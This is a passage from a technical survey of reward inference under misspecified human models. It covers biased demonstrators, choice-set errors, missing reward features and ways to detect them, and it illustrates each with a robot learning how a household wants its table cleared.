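where θ̃ is the robot's maximum-likelihood estimate, θ* is the truth, and the average is over the states the person visits. The bound covers only the error that comes from the wrong model, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would recover θ* from the same data.

With unlimited data, the robot settles on the θ̃ that makes the person's behaviour most probable on average. Because the log-likelihood curves downwards, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers its average by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This drop equals the divergence at θ* minus the divergence at θ̃, so it is at most the divergence at θ*. Rearranging gives the bound.

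We can check the bound using the person with w = 0.65 and β = 4, when the robot assumes β = 2. If w can range from 0.2 to 0.8, c is about 2.85 and the divergence at the true w is 0.035 nats, so the squared error should be at most 0.025. The robot settles on w = 0.8, so the actual squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225. The bound isn't always this close. If the robot assumes β = 8 instead, the bound is 0.098, while the actual squared error is 0.006.

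### Where the guarantee stops

The assumption fails in an ordinary case, where the reward is linear in several weights and the person answers a question with two options. The probability of each answer then depends on the weights only through their dot product with the difference in the options' features. Changing the weights in any direction that preserves this dot product leaves the log-probability unchanged, so no positive c satisfies the assumption.

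Asking different questions helps, because the same reasoning works if the log-likelihood curves downwards on average across questions. But the curve can still be very shallow. If both weights are free, β is 2, and half the questions are about F and G and half about F and M, then c is at most 0.03, so the bound is at least 68 times the divergence. That is too loose to be useful for most modelling errors.

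Log-concavity can also fail with a single parameter, if an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive as the parameter rises. Hong and colleagues give an example in a grid of nine squares, where going up is best for low and high values of θ but not for those in between. At home, walking to the cupboard might be the best first step both for someone who wants cloths to protect the plates and for someone who wants the trolley to save time, but not for someone whose θ lies between theirs.

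Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases: false beliefs about what one's actions will do, and an incorrect discount factor. In each case, the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error. These bounds are very loose. For example, with four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 133 nats.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In three gridworlds, the robot had to infer how much a person valued a distant goal compared with a safe stop on the way. Moves went astray 30% of the time, and the simulated person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft, the robot had to infer the landing pad's location from the actions of a pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning. In both tasks, small divergences led to small errors in the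 inferred reward.

For a test with real data, ten people from the researchers' laboratory played a simplified Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true person. As they moved the robot's model of the person step by step from near-perfect play towards this program, the error in the inferred reward fell.

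This is evidence that better models help, but the test made improvement easy. Each step moved the model straight towards the truth, whereas a designer who corrects one bias may leave another in place. Every task also had only one unknown reward parameter, so the tasks did not cover rewards with several weights, where the theorem's assumption is hardest to meet.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

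So far, the designer has known roughly which bias to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the robot can't work out both the bias and the reward from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair, a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns reward functions into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Someone who always carries the plates one at a time might care about the plates and plan well, be in a hurry and plan terribly, or have no preference and act out of habit.

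All of these explanations predict the behaviour perfectly, so further observation never changes their relative probabilities. New settings help with the ambiguities that Amin and Singh studied, but not necessarily with this one, because a planner can respond to each new setting in any way. Whatever the robot does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

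Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
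- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain about as much information, so none can be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer because it must also specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples rather than a proof. One is that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

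Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If the planner p and the reward R explain the behaviour, then so do the reward −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, and this second pair is only slightly more complex. In the table example, someone who picks F 77% of the time could have w = 0.8 and β = 2, or w = 0.2 and β = −2, where a negative β means they tend to pick the plan they value less. The robots in earlier sections avoided this problem only because their designers required β to be positive.

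Modelling loss aversion raises the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues' formula replaces each reward with a transformed reward, so the person behaves like a rational person who really has the transformed reward function. Their behaviour can't show whether their fear of breaking plates is an error or a preference, so the modeller has to judge which to call it.

A good fit to a person's behaviour does not show that the inferred reward function is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour that gives every action some probability can be explained exactly as noisy-rational behaviour under some reward function. If the person is biased, the robot can still compute that function precisely, but it need not be the person's own.

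### What has to be added

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann think progress is possible. People often agree about what someone wants and which of their actions are mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a small set that would let a robot infer the rest from data.

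Shah and colleagues tried two sets of assumptions. Both include the assumption that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because a person who always plans for the opposite of their reward is also consistent. So one set adds that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, and the other adds that the person is close to optimal.

The robot models the person's planner as a neural network with an approximate Bellman update built into its structure. If the robot knows some of the rewards, it trains the network to predict the person's behaviour from them. It then fixes the network and adjusts its estimates of the unknown rewards until the network reproduces what the person did. If it knows none of the rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

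The experiments used mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with 8,000 examples of behaviour from each simulated person. Six simulated people made choices without random noise: one was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two overvalued immediate rewards. Six more had the same planning habits but made noisy choices. The table gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

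| Robot's method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns planner without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Exact planning, assumes near-optimal choice | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

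Learning the planner therefore beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate network is much larger than this benefit, because with an optimal person exact planning earned 98.1% and the learning methods about 87%. The full results support the milder conclusion that the loss was roughly as large as the benefit. Exact planning was better for all six people without noise, but for noisy people it often did very badly, falling to 9% for two of them. A natural next step would be to combine exact planning with a few adjustable biases and an adjustable noise level.

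Starting from an optimal planner was essential. Without that step, the method that knew no rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet when the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a robot can find a planner and a reward function that together predict a person's actions well but reveal almost nothing about what the person wants.

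All of the people in these tests were simulated. The assumption that a person plans the same way in every situation is strong, since someone may be overconfident about carrying plates but cautious when driving. The tests also used far more data than a household could supply.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) gives up some of this flexibility by attributing irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. For example, someone might ignore the trolley because they have forgotten where it is. The robot infers both how the person's memory works and what they currently remember, using weighted samples of both. The method assumes that the person and the robot know how the environment works, and the memory model in its experiments is probably too simple to be realistic for people.

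A person's false beliefs also limit what a robot can predict about their behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies agents whose behaviour only partly reveals their *world model*, meaning their picture of how the environment works and what it rewards. The paper looks for the set of actions an agent might take after the environment changes, rather than for one correct explanation. A home robot could do the same, and ask for guidance when the possible explanations lead to different plans.

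### Which errors leave the ranking intact

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which modelling errors are harmless. They count an error as harmless if the robot, given unlimited data, learns a reward function that ranks all ways of behaving in the same order as the true one.

They prove that two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. A modelling error is harmless if the person behaves exactly as the robot's model would predict for a reward function changed in one of these ways. Of these changes, only scaling affects Boltzmann choice, so a robot that assumes Boltzmann choice with the wrong β will still get the ranking right if the person is Boltzmann-rational.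 If the person behaves in any other way, the error isn't harmless by this standard.

In the table-clearing example, the wrong β led to the wrong plan because the weights there have to add up to 1. Suppose instead that the weights on speed and care are free. For the same person, with w = 0.65 and β = 4, a robot that assumes β = 2 and asks about F, G and M will infer weights of 1.30 and 0.70. These are twice the true weights, so the robot correctly picks M. If the weights have to add up to 1, the robot can't double them, so it changes their ratio instead.

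*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about scale, provided the rescaled weights stay within the designer's limit. It studies people who act optimally for a reward close to the true one, in a setting where varied choices earn a bonus. The learned reward then works about as well in a new environment as the person's own behaviour would. More demonstrations do not remove the person's shortfall, which grows with the square of the error in β.

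Treating every change in the ranking as a failure doesn't separate small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between reward functions. They remove the differences that never affect the ranking, rescale both functions to the same length, and halve the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the rankings match and at most 1. They conclude that, even by this measure, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

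Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance. Weights of 1.30 and 0.70 are far from 0.65 and 0.35 by this measure but lead to the same choices. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 are close to 0.49 and 0.51, but the first pair favours F over G and the second favours G. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and leave open how often strong log-concavity holds.

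Their own measure has a drawback too. If F and G are the only plans, it puts the last two pairs of weights at the maximum distance of 1, although a robot that mistook one for the other would lose only 0.02. A tiny change in behaviour can make someone who is almost indifferent appear to have the opposite preference. Mistaking the preference is a serious error if the robot will later pursue the inferred reward where much more is at stake, but a trivial one if it will only ever clear this table.

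### One person, four verdicts

The optimist who imagines that F has care 0.5 shows how the encouraging and discouraging results are consistent. Suppose the optimist's true w is 0.2, so a robot that assumes no bias settles on 0.4. The divergence between the person and the robot's model is 0.071 nats. Hong and colleagues' bound then allows an error in w of up to 0.22, and the actual error is 0.20.

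Now suppose the robot considers only w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its belief moves towards 0.5, because that value fits the optimist's answers best. After about 60 answers, the odds against the true value are typically 20 to 1, so the log loss is about 3, compared with 1.10 for the prior. Log loss penalises confidence in a wrong value even when that value isn't far from the truth, so Chan and colleagues' finding that inference can be worse than the prior is compatible with a bounded error in the parameters.

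This bias reverses the ranking of F and G for an optimist with w = 0.4, so Skalse and Abate would not call it harmless. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, we can't tell from the answers whether this person is an optimist with w = 0.2 or a non-optimist with w = 0.4, since both pick F 40% of the time.

The robot needs other evidence to tell these two people apart. It could ask how many plates the person expects to break, or show them the likely result of each plan before they choose. An optimist who sees the broken plates in advance no longer has to guess how careful F is, so their choice depends on what they want. This works only for biases that come from false beliefs. A loss-averse person may see the same broken plates and still give them more weight than they would on reflection.

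## When the robot has the wrong options or lacks a feature

The optimist misjudged a plan they knew about, but people also fail to choose plans that never occurred to them. A robot that counts those plans as rejected can draw the wrong conclusion even when the person correctly judges every option they considered.

### A plan the person never considered

Suppose a person in a hurry (w = 0.8) has never thought of stacking the plates, so they don't know that the fast plan F exists. They choose between the gentle plan G and a worse one, D, which is to carry the plates one at a time while looking at a phone. D has speed 0 and care 0.5. The person picks G. With β = 2 and a uniform prior, the robot's new belief depends on which options it thinks the person had:

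| Assumed choice set | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and D (correct) | 0.371 | 0.334 | 0.295 |
| F, G and D | 0.497 | 0.334 | 0.169 |
| F and G | 0.512 | 0.333 | 0.154 |

Choosing G over D reveals little, because G is better for all three values of w. But if the robot thinks the person also turned down F, the same choice looks like strong evidence that they don't mind waiting.

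More choices make this worse. The person picks G 55% of the time, D 45% of the time, and F never. A robot that includes F in the choice set typically reaches 20 to 1 odds favoring w = 0.2 over w = 0.8 after about four choices. It then uses G every evening, which lowers this person's reward by 0.6 each time. A robot with the correct choice set would need about 270 choices to reach the same odds favoring w = 0.8 over w = 0.5, but its belief tends to move in the right direction.

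### Five kinds of choice-set error

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts errors in the robot's assumed choice set by how that set overlaps with the person's real one and by whether the person knew about the best option in either set. It leaves out cases where the person picks something outside the robot's set. The robot would then see a choice it considers impossible, and should fall back on some safe behaviour.

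To compare the classes, the experimenters simulated people who demonstrated a path across a grid of 400 squares, some covered in lava. The robot had to infer how much the person disliked lava and how much they minded each extra step. For every class, the experimenters drew six random pairs of choice sets in each of four grids. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own set, and the robot interpreted it using the other set.

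| Class | Robot's assumed choice set | Did the person know the best option? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | only some of the person's options | yes | too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | all of the person's options and more | yes | too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | some of the person's options and some others | yes | too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | all of the person's options and more | no | too low | 0.228 |
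| B3 | some of the person's options and some others | no | no clear pattern | 2.059 |

Regret here compares the robot with one that knows the person's real choice set, so it can be negative. Median regret was 0 in every class, which means the error often changed the robot's belief without changing its plan.

The confidence column is surprising because, if people chose perfectly, each extra option in the assumed set could only rule out more reward functions, making the robot more certain, not less. The table-clearing robot that wrongly includes F is in class B2, and it does become more certain, with a belief entropy of 1.01 nats compared with 1.09 for the correct update. The class alone therefore doesn't seem to determine whether a robot will be over- or underconfident.

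### When the errors cancel out

The mean regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if any pair of choice sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, and if the person gives the same feedback whichever of the two sets they have. If the robot loses 0.3 by assuming set Y when the true set is X, it gains 0.3 by assuming X for the same demonstration when the true set is Y, so the regret averages to zero over the two cases.

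The second condition holds in A1 and A2 because a perfect chooser picks the best option, which is in both sets. It fails when the person doesn't know the best option, and it can fail for anyone who makes random mistakes. The first condition is no more reliable in practice, because a designer who habitually assumes that people have more options than they do will produce A2 errors but no A1 errors to balance them.

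### Believing the opposite

In class B3, the robot can infer the opposite of a person's true preferences. One simulated person had to choose between two long paths full of lava and picked the one with slightly less. The robot's set of options contained that path and several shorter ones with less lava. Since the person seemed to have chosen the worst path available, the robot inferred that they liked both lava and long paths. The largest regret in this class was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

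B2 is milder because the robot's set includes everything the person turned down, so the robot can still infer that the person preferred their choice to something else. The effect is small in the dinner-table example. A robot that thinks the options were F and G assigns probability 0.154 to w = 0.8, compared with 0.169 if it also includes D. B2 is also easier to correct, since the person will soon pick D, which this robot thinks is impossible.

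These choice sets were all random, so Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic case. They used a fifth grid and a person who took "goal" to mean that every path had to end there. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot considered that path but the person did not, so the robot misread the person's long demonstration through lava, with a regret of 0.666. This is one constructed example, but it is easy to imagine someone misunderstanding real instructions in this way.

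### Should the robot assume more options or fewer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Their own goal example shows the risk, since the harm came from an option that only the robot considered. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) instead deliberately underestimate the choice set.

The table-clearing example gives some support to underestimating the person's options. Suppose a careful person with w = 0.2 knows about F, G and D and picks G, but the robot assumes that they considered only G and D. Its belief in w = 0.2 rises to 0.371 instead of 0.497, so the robot learns in the right direction but more slowly than it could.

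Leaving out an option can also mislead the robot. Someone with w = 0.5 who knows about F, G and the trolley plan M will probably pick M. If the robot omits G from the options, M looks like the careful choice, and w = 0.2 becomes the most probable value at 0.425. With all three options, w = 0.5 would have been the most probable by a small margin, at 0.356.

Neither habit is safe in general, and the better one depends on whether the person knew about the options in doubt, which the robot can often easily ask. Showing the person pictures of F, G and M before they choose takes a few seconds and fixes most of the choice set. Demonstrations have too many alternatives to show, but the robot could ask about the one or two that would change its conclusion most.

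### When the reward leaves something out

The robot can know every option and still lack a feature that the person cares about. Suppose stacked plates clatter and a baby is asleep next door. The person has w = 0.8, but tonight the noise of plan F lowers its reward from 0.8 to −0.2. Plan G is silent, so its reward is still 0.2. With β = 2, the person picks F 31% of the time.

A robot whose model includes only speed and care can reproduce that figure exactly with w = 0.3. It then infers that a person in a hurry is worried about the plates, and asking about F and G again will only make it more certain of this.

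In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) look for signs that no value of θ is right. Their robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, as in the methods for estimating how reliable a person is, but uses β to judge whether its features are adequate. If the features describe what the person wants, some θ will make the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, and β will be high. If the behaviour looks random under every θ, β will be low for all of them, and the robot should suspect that it lacks a feature. As before, β is meaningful only if θ has a fixed length.

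A low β also limits the damage. Suppose the robot considers β = 0.1 and β = 2 equally likely, and the person twice rejects a plan with speed 1 and care 1 in favour of one that scores 0 on both, because the first plan is noisy. Each rejection multiplies the odds of β = 0.1 by about 4. If the person then picks G over F, the odds of w = 0.2 against w = 0.8 rise by a factor of only 1.13, instead of the usual 3.3.

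### Demonstrations the robot couldn't explain

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The robot compared 19 sets of weights at nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Two people came too close to the laptop, so the most probable β for all 12 demonstrations together was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not one of the robot's features, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as it should.

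The same instruction gave a different result when the person started in another position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and these made the robot confident that the laptop was what mattered. Other people ignored the laptop, and their paths gave low confidence. Pooling all 12 lowered the robot's confidence, but it still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

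A feature the robot already has can also look like a missing one. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every moment, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to table height immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, as people normally do with a cup of coffee. Single demonstrations gave no clear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the right weights.

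### Learning less from a puzzling push

For corrections, the robot needs an answer while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how much effort the person wasted:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower it a little by accident. That push is a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ is low.

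The robot then multiplies the gradient update of Bajcsy and colleagues by p, the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, so it follows the original rule when p = 1 and learns nothing from the push when p = 0. To connect β̂ with p, the researchers told another 12 people what to correct and recorded single corrections from them. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The pushes it couldn't explain still changed its known features noticeably, so a robot using the original rule would have learned from them.

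In the final study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods performed about the same. Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated (p = 0.0046), but didn't think the robot understood the task any better. That seems fair, since the robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright and had only stopped learning false preferences about height.

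Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then stop and ask, or discard the correction and carry on. Discarding it is convenient when the push was an accident. But if the person cares about something the designer never thought of, pushing may be their only way to make the robot notice, so asking is the better default in jobs where an interruption does little harm.

### Why a missing feature can go unnoticed

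Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a low β comes from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people choose. Someone who has one of the systematic biases described earlier, or who never knew about the best option, could also produce a low β.

More seriously, β may not fall at all. In the example of the person with the sleeping baby, the robot might also ask about the trolley, which is silent. The person's rewards for F, G and M are −0.2, 0.2 and 0.64. A robot that estimates both w and β can match every answer probability exactly with w = 0.43 and β = 6. Its estimate of w is then wrong, and it treats the person as three times as reliable as they are.

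This happens because three plans have only two independent differences in reward, and the robot has two numbers to adjust. A fourth plan exposes the error slowly. If the person could also stack the plates silently with cloths between them (speed 1, care 0.5), the robot would predict that they choose this over G 71% of the time, but they would actually do so 80% of the time. It would take about 100 answers for that gap to exceed two standard errors. A richer reward function has more numbers to adjust, so exposing a failure takes even more varied evidence.

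### More answers, worse behaviour

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how much a missing feature hurts a robot's learning. They simulated 500 people with random weights on three features of a robot arm's motion: its distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration, then answered ten questions about which of two motions they preferred.

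One learner was the Bayesian method of Bıyık and colleagues, and the other was a set of three neural networks that predicted reward from the robot's state without using any of the features. Mehta and Losey trained the networks to score the person's demonstration above slightly distorted copies of it, and to score preferred motions above rejected ones.

With all three features, the Bayesian learner had lower regret than the networks. With one feature removed, its regret rose as it received more answers, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. By the tenth question, the networks had significantly lower regret. The results with a feature removed are averages over three versions of the test, each missing a different feature.

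Corrections gave a similar result. Ten simulated people taught three tasks, each with two relevant features, through one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot knew only the distance to the goal, a learner that relied on that feature treated every correction as information about the goal. The networks had significantly lower regret in two tasks but not in the third (p = 0.074). When the robot knew both features, the networks matched the feature-based learners in one task but did worse than at least one of those learners in the other two.

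Dropping hand-chosen features is therefore reasonable when the designer can't predict what people will care about, but wasteful when the designer's list of features is already complete. The networks still depend on what the robot can sense. If the robot's state doesn't include whether the baby is asleep, the robot can't learn when to be quiet.

### When the robot misjudges what happened

A robot with a complete list of features can still infer the wrong weights if it measures those features badly. Suppose its camera can't see the floor, so it misses some breakages and gives plan F a care score of 0.4 instead of 0. A person with w = 0.55 slightly prefers F and picks it often enough for the robot to infer that F is better by 0.1. Because the robot overestimates F's care, it infers from this gap that w is 0.44 instead of 0.55.

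While the camera is broken, the robot correctly chooses F over G, because the error in w cancels the error in care. After someone repairs the camera, the robot sees that F breaks plates but still estimates w at 0.44, so it wrongly switches to G.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study how such errors spread when the robot never sees the true state. Their robot estimates the probability of each hidden state from its observations, using a learned model of how the world changes and what its sensors report. Errors in that model distort the state estimates, which distort the features of each trajectory, which in turn distort the reward weights that the robot fits to the person's comparisons. Their bound on the error in the weights has three parts:

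error ≲ sampling error + error from the state estimates + regularisation error.

Regularisation is a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when some combinations of features hardly vary. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. More comparisons do not directly reduce the other two parts of the error. If ε is the average error in the state estimates, both parts are of order √ε with the regularisation that the theorem uses, so the robot has to cut ε to a quarter to halve them. Once N reaches the order of 1/ε, further comparisons help little, and it makes more sense to improve the sensors or the model.

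The theorem is more useful for this pattern than for its numbers, because the sampling term contains a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length. With ten steps, and feature and weight vectors of norm at most 1, that factor is nearly 500 million.

The result also requires the hidden state to forget its past quickly, so that old errors fade. More exactly, Zolnouri and Cayci require

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

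where κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap whatever the current state is, and κ_Φ does the same for observations. Plates stay where people put them, so two different arrangements of a table usually lead to two different arrangements a moment later. That makes κ_P zero, and the condition then fails for every value of κ_Φ. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic settings.

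They also assume that the person's answers depend on the state estimates an ideal observer would form from the robot's observations. But if a person standing in the kitchen can see a broken plate on the floor that the robot's camera can't, their answers depend on something that even a perfect model of the camera would not capture.

### Predicting answers the robot hasn't seen

The simplest check on a finished inference is the held-out test that researchers already use with real people, and it can catch a choice-set error. The robot that wrongly includes F becomes certain that the person who has never heard of F has w = 0.2, so it expects them to pick F 17% of the time. By that estimate, there is only about a 2% chance that they would never pick F in 20 choices. If that happens, the designer should ask whether the person knows that F exists.

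But this check covers only the kinds of questions the designer holds out. The robot that assumed β = 2 and settled on w = 0.3 for the person with the sleeping baby would pass any test of questions about F and G. If the designer holds out answers about G and M, the robot predicts that the person will pick M 52% of the time, but they pick it 71% of the time. About 30 answers would be enough to notice the difference. Held-out questions should therefore include plans, rooms and times of day that the robot did not learn from, although nobody can be sure of including the one that would reveal the error.

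### Asking the same question twice

Asking the same question again can help to explain a low β. Suppose the person rejects a plan that is both faster and more careful. They will often change their answer if they are answering carelessly, but will probably repeat it if they object to the plan's noise. Consistent answers that the robot can't explain suggest that its options, its features or its model of the person's judgement are wrong, and lowering β would hide this.

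The robot has to leave some time between the two questions, because a person who remembers their first answer may simply repeat it. Consistency also doesn't show which kind of error the robot has made, or whether it has made one at all when its predictions are good. An optimist who always expects the plates to survive will answer consistently. Someone may also change their answer for a good reason, such as a baby waking up.

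### Testing behaviour on a new task

The designer can also test the robot by giving it tasks it hasn't learned from and comparing its choices with the person's. Brown and co-authors call the general problem *value alignment verification*. One well-chosen task is enough to reveal the error in the robot that settled on w = 0.3. Stacking the plates with cloths between them is worth 0.9 to the person, and G is worth 0.2. The robot values the stacking at 0.65 and G at 0.70, so it picks G and fails the test.

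Passing is harder to interpret, because a robot that correctly picks M when F, G and M are available could have any w between 1/4 and 2/3. Adding plans that are nearly tied for this person would narrow the range, but people find those plans the hardest to judge. Success in one scene may also be weak evidence of success in the next, as in Wilde and Alonso-Mora's driving experiments.

The test is also limited by what its writer thinks to include. A designer who didn't think of noise when choosing the features is unlikely to write a test task involving a sleeping baby. Letting the household propose some of the tasks would help, especially if the designer asks them what the robot has done to annoy them.
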